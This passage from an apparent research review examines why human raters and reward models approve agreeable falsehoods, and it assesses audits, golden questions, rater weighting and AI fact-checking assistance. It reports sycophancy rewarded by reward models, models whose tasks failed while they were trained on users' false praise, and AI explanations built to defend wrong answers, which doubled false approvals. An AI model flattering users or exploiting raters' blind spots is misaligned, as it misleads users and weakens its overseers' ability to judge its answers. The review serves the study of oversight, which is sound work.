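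People also cannot easily tell whether personal advice helped them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, and 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. So asking people about outcomes is feasible, and most have acted by then. But the advice did not improve well-being in a lasting way compared with talking about hobbies. Someone who felt better after three weeks could have credited the chatbot for an improvement that would have happened anyway, and the control group was needed to show this.

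### What users do next

Developers can collect some hindsight feedback without asking for a second rating. Users complain, correct the chatbot or undo its work, any of which may point to an error. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), for instance, a language model reads the user's next message, checks whether it contains information that could have improved the previous answer and, if so, writes a short hint for training.

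*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations. About 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then built a dataset of 186,000 examples from such messages and used it to train reward models.

Their larger reward model scored 65.6% on a test of identifying correct answers, compared with 60.6% to 64.4% for eight reward models trained mostly on ordinary preference pairs. This suggests that users' reactions carry some information about correctness. But the new model was built on a more recent language model than most of the others, which may explain some of the difference.

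Users also complain about good answers. Peng and colleagues found that people often objected when a chatbot had rightly refused a request. They corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. The corrections raised their smaller reward model's score from 28.5% to 90.4% on tests where refusing was the right response, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on tests where the chatbot should have answered. A few hundred mistaken complaints can evidently change what a reward model favours. Users who object when a chatbot accurately corrects their beliefs could have a similar effect, but Peng and colleagues did not check for this.

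Praise can mislead because users often cannot see whether a task succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on conversations in which simulated customers had seemed satisfied. In a customer-service test, the customers could not see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the model for cancellations it had not made. A separate model classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures.

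When trained on customers' reactions, the larger of the two models Kongsilp tested fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4% over 30 days. Models trained only on true successes also declined, to 13%, so false praise was probably not the only cause. On airline tasks, which both groups had practised, the models trained on true successes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%. Each group had only three runs.

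In a separate shopping simulation, customers knew the outcome but were polite about failure. An early version of the model that interpreted their reactions sometimes took thanks for trying as approval, and three of the five chatbots trained with it stopped completing purchases. A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Kongsilp suggests using returned products and cancelled bookings as later signals, since people do not keep an unwanted product out of politeness, but did not test this.

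Cursor already trains its Composer model on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues compared the newly trained version with the old one in a live trial. Users kept the new version's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Kept code is better evidence of correctness than a thumbs-up, although people also keep code with bugs they have not found.

Users can help a model repair its answer by saying what is wrong with it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two language models revise answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's later complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of revisions that dealt with the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

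These figures measure whether the revision addressed the complaint, not whether the complaint was right. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these conversations. The researchers therefore ran a cleaner test by planting errors in good answers and writing feedback that explained the fix. Repair rates rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one.

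Earlier results were less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a strong model answered questions that had drawn complaints, both with and without being shown the complaint. A reward model preferred the version informed by the complaint only 44% of the time, even when it was also given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that automatic judges are part of the problem. On real conversations where only the revision informed by the complaint had dealt with the issue, their judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An automatic judge that misses the error can therefore discard the information that hindsight provides.

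Some complaints also apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classifier labeled only 47.9% of complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question, and the rest as personal, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe. A developer who wants to measure correctness should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to check the answer, and base the reward on the result of the check.

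User complaints can also supply test prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports results on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. This kind of test covers mistakes that matter to users but misses any that users didn't notice.

### Auditing a random sample

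To find errors that nobody reported, a developer can draw answers at random and check them against ground truth. Suppose auditors check 500 answers that raters approved and find that 95 were wrong. The estimated share of wrong answers among all approved ones is 95/500, or 19%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 500) = 0.034,

or about 3.4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 15.6% and 22.4%. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

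This calculation works only if the sample is random and the auditors can settle every case. Suppose they settle 400 of the 500 and find 76 of those wrong, which is again 19%. The share of wrong answers in the full sample could be anywhere from about 15%, if the other 100 were all correct, to about 35%, if they were all wrong. Auditors should therefore report unresolved cases instead of dropping them, especially for health or relationship advice, where the outcome may never be clear.

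The 19% is also not the false approval rate. To estimate that, auditors need to sample rejected answers as well. If raters approved 74% of all answers, and auditors found errors in 19% of the approved answers and 23% of the rejected ones, the false approval rate would be

(0.74 × 0.19) / (0.74 × 0.19 + 0.26 × 0.23) = 70%.

An audit covers the answers that real users received, unlike a test of raters on questions whose answers developers already know. Developers can also ask raters to forecast the audit's results.

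### Using an audit to correct a reward model

The simplest correction adjusts an average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for automatic judges that applies equally to human raters:

corrected average = average rating − average of (rating − audited verdict),

where the first average covers all the answers and the second covers only the audited ones. A rating is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and a verdict is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

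Suppose raters approve 80% of answers that agree with the user and 60% of answers that disagree. An audit finds that 70% of the agreeing answers and 75% of the disagreeing ones are correct. Raters therefore overrated agreeing answers by 10 points and underrated disagreeing ones by 15, and correcting for this turns a 20-point advantage for agreement into a 5-point disadvantage. With 500 audited answers in each group, the audit verdicts alone would give that 5-point difference a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the developer would know that agreeing answers should not have such a large advantage, but not whether they should be penalized.

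When raters are often wrong, combining their ratings with an audit can give a less precise estimate than the audit alone. In the earlier example of 100 answers, raters wrongly approved 14 and wrongly rejected 20. With 10,000 ratings with the same error rates and 500 audited answers, the corrected estimate of the share of correct answers has a margin of error of 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 500 audit verdicts alone.

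Training requires a score for each answer, and adjusting the scores of whole groups would also penalise answers that were right to agree. A developer could instead train the reward model further on audited pairs in which raters preferred a wrong answer to a correct one. Alternatively, they could train a second model to predict the raters' error from the question and answer, and subtract its prediction from the reward. Either model could learn on which subjects agreement tends to be wrong, if the audit includes enough such cases. A random sample may contain few of them, so auditors can check a larger share of agreeing answers and give each one less weight to compensate.

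The audit also needs to confirm that a suspected bias is a bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), researchers corrected an automatic judge for favouring long summaries, but people had also given longer summaries higher scores in that dataset. The correction reduced the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Penalising agreement with users could do similar damage where most users are right.

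The developer should keep part of the audited sample out of training and use it to measure whether the false approval rate and the reward tilt have fallen. The developer also needs a fresh sample for each new version of the language model, because a model trained against the corrected reward will give different answers, and the old audit contains no examples of any new kind of error that raters miss.

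## Can raters be tested, trained and weighted so that their verdicts follow the truth?

An audit finds raters' mistakes after they have entered the data. Rater calibration is meant to prevent those mistakes, or at least reduce their influence. A developer can test raters on questions with known answers, pay or train them according to the results, and give more weight to the verdicts of those who do well.

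These methods are good at catching careless raters. Agreeable falsehoods are harder to catch, because a careful rater who shares the user's mistaken belief also accepts them. Many of the tests compare raters with each other or with a reward model instead of ground truth, so a rater can pass and still be wrong.

### Calibration to the truth or to other people

If a rater is calibrated to the truth, about 80% of the answers they call correct with 80% confidence are correct. A rater can instead be calibrated to other people's preferences, so that when they predict that 80% of people will prefer an answer, about 80% do. Suppose 70% of people prefer the reassuring answer about wine and diazepam to the warning. A rater calibrated to preferences should give the reassuring answer a 70% chance of being preferred, but one calibrated to the truth should give it almost no chance of being correct.

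Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained automated raters (language models that judge other models' answers) to predict preferences. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a range of personas, choose between two answers to each of 50,000 prompts. They then trained Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to predict the choices, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. Gemma's predictions matched the majority preference on 87% of test pairs, compared with 78% when they asked the untrained model for its confidence. On another dataset, the trained model agreed with the majority of three human experts on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

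The same model scored only 47% on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. JudgeBench presents each pair in both orders, and a judge that guessed but picked the same answer both times would score about 50%. The model scored 40% on the knowledge questions. The training may not have caused these low scores, since Li and colleagues give no JudgeBench result for Gemma before training, and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 45%. Even so, a rater can evidently predict preferences well while being unreliable about facts.

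### Test questions with known answers

Developers often mix golden questions into human raters' work to check whether the raters are right. These look like ordinary rating tasks, but the developer already knows the answers. Developers can use the results to decide who keeps working, who earns a bonus and who needs more training, such as practice at fact-checking.

Golden questions can also correct raters' stated confidence. If a rater is 90% sure of each of 50 verdicts and 35 turn out to be right, the developer can treat that rater's "90%" as 70%. The correction holds only for answers similar to those in the golden questions. If the same rater is 90% sure of their verdicts on agreeable falsehoods but only 40% of those verdicts are right, treating them as 70% reliable still gives them far too much weight.

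Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested the method with 90 people recruited online. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction, such as "Please select Response 1", which made the checks easy to recognise.

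People who answered both golden questions correctly chose the expected answer on 92.2% of the other seven questions, compared with 81.1% for people who missed at least one. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Golden questions therefore separated better raters from worse ones somewhat more clearly, but the difference between the two kinds of check could easily be chance. Even the larger gap is less than one question out of seven. The experiment cannot show whether checks make people more careful, because everyone in it faced some kind of check.

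Two questions are too few to judge an individual rater. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 49% chance of getting both right, and one who is right 40% of the time has a 16% chance. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 12, the first rater would pass 89% of the time and the second 6%.

### When a reward model chooses the test questions

Someone has to decide the answers to golden questions, and expert checking is expensive. Liu, Cai and colleagues instead chose pairs for which a reward model predicted with near certainty which answer people would prefer. They also used a reward model to filter the other seven questions, keeping only pairs for which it gave the earlier human choice a probability above 90%. "Accuracy" in their experiment therefore means agreement with earlier raters on pairs where a reward model also agreed with them.

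That may be adequate for their task, which included requests for help with smuggling weapons and cyberbullying a classmate. It is riskier for factual questions. In Sharma and colleagues' test, a reward model usually scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare denial. If a developer turned pairs like these into golden questions, a rater who correctly chose the denial would fail and lose the bonus. These questions would select raters who make the same mistakes as the reward model, and their ratings would train the next one.

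In support of their method, Liu, Cai and colleagues found that a reward model's most confident predictions matched existing labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets. But those labels mostly record preferences, so matching them does not show that the preferred answers were correct. Choosing questions by confidence also leaves out the subtle cases in which raters most need testing. The researchers suggest having human experts screen the reward model's selections, which would help if the experts checked the facts instead of adding their own preferences.

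A test of whether raters can spot agreeable falsehoods would need questions with known answers. It could use ordinary user questions that contain common misconceptions that experts have refuted. It would also need cases in which the user is right, because otherwise raters could pass by always choosing the answer that disagrees with the user.

### Paying for monitored quality

Some of the same researchers studied how to pay raters when developers can check only part of their work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled a rater who considers some comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. They analysed the problem mathematically and ran simulations based on real preference datasets, but did not pay any raters.

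Having an expert check the rater's choices is inefficient for preferences, because when people are split almost evenly between two answers, a careful rater will often disagree with the expert, just as a guesser would. On three of the four datasets, distinguishing a fully careful rater from one who sometimes guesses would take roughly 100 to 500 checks, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, would take far fewer. Factual questions should also need fewer checks if the expert knows the answer, because a careful and competent rater would seldom disagree.

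Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice and checking whether they make the same choice. In their model, the probability of a match is

½ + ½ × η × (1 − δ),

where η is the share of comparisons that the rater considers carefully, and δ reflects how often careful choices change anyway. If δ is 0.02, a rater who is careful 95% of the time repeats 97% of choices, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 89%. This measures effort without an expert, but it does not measure correctness. A rater who sincerely believes that wine is safe with diazepam will approve the reassuring answer both times and get full marks for consistency.

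A developer can then use the results to set pay, either by giving a fixed bonus to everyone above a threshold or by paying in proportion to the score. The developer loses something by being unable to observe effort directly. For raters who dislike uncertain pay, the researchers prove that this loss shrinks faster under proportional pay as the number of checks, n, grows. It falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√(n log n) for a bonus. If these rates held exactly, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 25% of its earlier size with proportional pay and 44% with a bonus. A bonus gives raters little reason to do better than they need to pass, so they reduce their effort towards the threshold and luck decides more of the outcomes.

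Better incentives can reduce guessing, but they cannot supply knowledge that a rater lacks. In Wen and colleagues' study, for instance, readers earned more for correct verdicts but still accepted many wrong answers.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Developers can also ask several people to judge each answer and take the majority verdict. Suppose five raters work independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

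10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%.

If the answers are agreeable falsehoods that many people believe, each rater might be right only 40% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority would then be right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Adding raters would make the majority even less accurate.

| Number of raters | Majority right when each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority right when each rater is right 40% of the time |
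|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while making verdicts on agreeable falsehoods worse. If a fifth of the answers are agreeable falsehoods and the rest are ordinary, using five raters instead of one raises overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, but it also raises the false approval rate for the agreeable falsehoods from 60% to 68%. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would miss the second increase and conclude that majority voting had worked.

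Something similar could have happened with Wen and colleagues' trained model. Individual evaluators accepted 65% of its wrong answers to reading questions. If each evaluator had independently had a 65% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a majority of five would have accepted 76% of them.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

A simple majority counts every vote equally. The Dawid-Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is and weights the votes accordingly, without needing known answers:

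1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each possible verdict when the provisional truth is "correct" and when it is "wrong".
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more influence to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For the third step, the method multiplies probabilities:

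P(true verdict is t) ∝ share of answers with true verdict t × product, over all raters, of P(this rater's verdict if the truth is t).

If a rater is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, with accuracy q, their vote has a weight of ln[q/(1 − q)]. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41. One 90% rater therefore narrowly outvotes five 60% raters who all vote the other way.

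*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. Raters could prefer either answer or call it a tie. Their average estimated reliability was 0.65, where random choice would give 0.33. Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The method classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all raters were weighted equally, and the researchers left these ties out of training.

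They then trained Llama-3-8B directly on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agreed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, its win rate was 46.6%, compared with 43.7% after ordinary training on the same dataset. Discarding the comparisons in which raters reported the least confidence gave 45.2%. Weighting pairs by agreement without first estimating reliability gave 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary training. With Qwen2.5-7B and the same training procedure, however, the full method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

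These results concern approval rather than truth. The raters judged helpfulness, and Huang and colleagues explain that their estimated "true" preference summarizes conflicting opinions and is not a single objectively correct answer. They did not test whether the trained models were more truthful or less sycophantic.

The method can fail badly on verdicts of correctness when raters share a mistake. Suppose five people judge 80 ordinary answers and 20 agreeable falsehoods. One is an expert who judges all 100 correctly. The other four judge the ordinary answers correctly but accept every falsehood. Because the four always agree, the method scores them as right about all 100 answers and the expert as right about only 80. It then gives the expert's vote the least weight. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the truth is fixed, so it counts four people with the same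 misconception as four separate pieces of evidence.

A developer can reduce this risk by including audited answers and fixing their verdicts in advance, so the method measures some of the raters' errors against ground truth. Estimating separate error rates for answers that agree with the user would also help, because a rater who is reliable about most questions may be unreliable about the beliefs they share with the user.

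### Agreement and consistency are weak evidence

Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable raters are. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labelled 48 conversations for sycophancy. Pairs of labellers agreed 80.6% of the time on whether the user had given a cue that might invite agreement, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. The overall verdicts on sycophancy were more reliable, with an alpha of 0.67.

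Raters can agree more often than chance because they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction. People who spend their shifts reading about abuse or self-harm, for example, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If these conditions affected 20% of ratings and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer in those ratings, an even split would become 53% to 47%, a reward advantage of 0.12 for the validating answer. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

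Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than it appears. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48

independent raters. For an evenly split preference, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points instead of 3. These are illustrations, not measurements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways of testing for the bias but have not shown that it exists, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among the people who rate chatbots' answers. Their argument does explain why checking raters against each other would miss such a bias, since raters with the same bias would still agree.

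Individual raters can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In that exchange, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, another person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

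The researchers then measured how much each person's ratings varied within a type of harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65, so averaging across raters would not fully remove the effect of inconsistency. In simulations with five raters per request, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

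This shows that the choice of raters can change the training data considerably, but it doesn't show that the new labels were better. The dataset has no ground truth for harm, and the more consistent raters may simply have applied a stricter standard. Using only the less consistent raters also flipped some verdicts. Even on factual questions, someone with a firm misconception could be more consistent than someone who is unsure but usually right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

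Repeated questions are still a cheap way to find unreliable ratings. The researchers recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual. Attention checks are not a substitute, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed them. Demographic and psychological characteristics did not usefully predict inconsistency, so developers cannot easily screen for it when hiring.

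### Does better calibration make models less sycophantic?

No study has yet shown that testing, training or weighting human raters makes a language model trained on their verdicts less sycophantic. The golden-question experiment measured raters without training a model on their answers, and the work on payment was theoretical. Huang and colleagues trained models but measured only how often the models' answers won comparisons.

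An experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closest to testing the link, but it uses simulated evaluators. A language model checks a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. If the answer is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, where s is the evaluator's suggestibility and ranges from 0 to 1.5. Accepting a wrong answer earns more reward when s is above 1. During training, the model also sees a label showing how suggestible the evaluator is. The researchers hypothesize that the model will accept fewer wrong answers if they later give it the label for a strict evaluator. This approach tries to limit the damage from suggestible raters without making the raters more accurate, and it requires the developer to know which raters are suggestible.

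Developers can at least give automated raters written instructions against sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemma model chose between answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this because their reward model scored answers on named behaviours, each with its own weight. When they penalised sycophancy directly, the reward model's ratings of the same content depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

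## Do evidence, critiques and expertise help raters reject agreeable falsehoods?

When none of the raters knows the answer, better incentives and weighting cannot help, but a developer can give the raters evidence, critiques or more time, or hire people who already know the subject.

Evidence, critiques and expertise can make raters more accurate, but the form of the help matters. Relevant quotations have helped inexperienced raters, while an AI's verdicts and explanations have often led raters to accept its mistakes. The experiments mostly used ordinary errors rather than falsehoods that the rater or the user wanted to believe, so they are only indirect evidence about agreeable falsehoods.

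### Dividing the work between people and an AI

The most detailed experiment is in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The ground truth was the majority verdict of three people with special training in fact-checking.

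The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported the claims, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that produced this verdict as the AI's confidence. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 75%.

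The 475 human raters, recruited online, could search the web but had no help from the AI. The AI was more accurate overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people therefore gave better results than using either people or the AI alone.

| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
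|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%) |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. This method also does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that it did not pass to people. Those 125 are three-quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3% accuracy. An AI that had learned a popular misconception could repeat it in nearly all 50 runs, and its confidence would then be too high for the sentence to go to human raters.

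These results also don't give the false approval rate, because rejecting a true sentence lowers accuracy just as accepting a false one does.

### Why quotations helped and verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each to find out what kind of help works best. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

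| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) |

Quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points of accuracy when the AI was right but lost about 16 when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, accepting its mistakes on sentences they would often have judged correctly on their own.

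The likely explanation is that raters have to decide for themselves what a quotation proves, but can easily skip that step when given a verdict with reasons. The AI could also find a useful page and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, even though raters spent longest on them, so the selection itself seems to have helped. Jain and colleagues could not test this explanation directly because they did not check whether the quotations were sound when the AI's verdict was wrong.

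Raters relied too much on the AI even though the researchers had told them in several places that it could be wrong. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy.

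Whether verdicts help on average depends on how often they are right:

change in accuracy = p × gain when the AI is right − (1 − p) × loss when it is wrong,

where p is the AI's accuracy. With the gain of 14.7 points and loss of 16.5 points in the table, verdicts help if the AI is right more than 53% of the time. At 90% they would add about 12 points, and at 40% they would subtract 4, assuming that the gain and loss stayed the same. An assistant could therefore look useful across all questions and still make raters worse at rejecting a falsehood that it shares with them.

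*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better balance between the benefits and harms of AI advice. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. People checked whether cases met various legal requirements, and the AI did better than unassisted people on every one. Assisted reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. DeepMind's raters had a harder task in this respect, because they saw the AI's verdicts on the sentences where those verdicts were least reliable.

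### The benefit faded with practice

The 91.3% figure comes from a later round with 264 raters, who all saw the quotations. On the uncertain sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first round. However, Jain and colleagues had invited people back from earlier rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The later round had no unassisted group to show how much.

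A third round included such a group. By then, unassisted raters judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% in the second round. Practice had apparently improved their accuracy about as much as quotations had earlier, although more accurate raters may also have been more likely to return. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

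Experienced raters had probably learned to find and weigh sources themselves, so the AI's selection added little, while its mistaken verdicts could still mislead them. Dividing the work was still useful. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when raters judged the uncertain sentences unassisted and 90.5% when they had quotations. A developer who tested an assistant only on beginners would not know whether it helped or harmed the same raters a few months later.

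### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, a 2023 paper by Si and colleagues, had already reported a similar pattern. According to Jain and colleagues' review of this work, showing people retrieved passages avoided over-reliance. Showing them explanations for both sides also reduced it, but made them more likely to reject correct help.

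A newer experiment lets us estimate how much explanations raise the false approval rate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the United States to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong, such as giving Alberta as the location of a study in Scotland. Each participant could consult either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or another AI's explanation.

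| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct verdict | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Share of correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False approval rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. People with explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups because they also accepted more correct answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a five-point drop from the full article to the explanation and miss that the false approval rate more than doubled.

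The explanations were unusually one-sided because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected to the wrong ones anyway. Participants believed it was checking whether the answers were correct. An honest checker would presumably mislead people less often, but a sycophantic chatbot that defends a user's mistake gives much the same kind of explanation.

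Participants who saw explanations did not trust them more than other participants trusted the paragraphs or articles. But they trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who saw paragraphs and 4.1 for those who saw articles. Asking raters whether they trust an assistant may therefore not reveal its influence on them.

For answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations, and somewhat more accurate than those with three extracted paragraphs. The extracts may have left out something participants needed, and they seem to have tended to reject answers they could not confirm.

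### Harder questions and newer models

DeepMind's division of labour depended on the AI having low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the DeepMind work, tested the approach with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions. Some required specialist knowledge or reading a long document, and others asked whether someone was being deceptive.

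GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority vote of lay raters was right 49.9% of the time. Sending uncertain cases to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain the study was too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

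The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the AI's least confident questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, so offering two answers does not ensure that raters compare them.

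Another method split each question into smaller parts and sent the uncertain parts to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not change on the deception questions. The AI had split the deception questions into parts about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. A checker that verifies each claim in a chatbot's answer could similarly miss that the answer flatters the user by leaving things out.

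### Critiques and debates

A critique points out a possible mistake for the rater to check. OpenAI's 2024 model CriticGPT writes critiques of computer code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critic models that find more real problems also tend to invent more, and invented problems could persuade raters to reject correct answers.

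In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Results with human judges have varied. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two rounds of debate helped people answer hard reading questions. Debate has worked better when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read. Jain and colleagues report that the benefit largely disappears when the judge has the same information as the debaters, and that extra rounds add little.

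DeepMind tested debate by showing raters two complete outputs from its fact-checker, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, not significantly different from the 67.3% for raters without help. They neither over-relied on the AI's mistakes nor benefited from its correct arguments. This was a weak version of debate, since the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and the outputs were so long that raters may have ignored them.

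Critiques and debates might help raters more with agreeable falsehoods than with ordinary errors, because they give raters a reason to doubt an answer that already seems right. None of these experiments tested this. Testing it would require selecting raters who believed the falsehood and measuring how many changed their minds.

### Do experts judge citations better?

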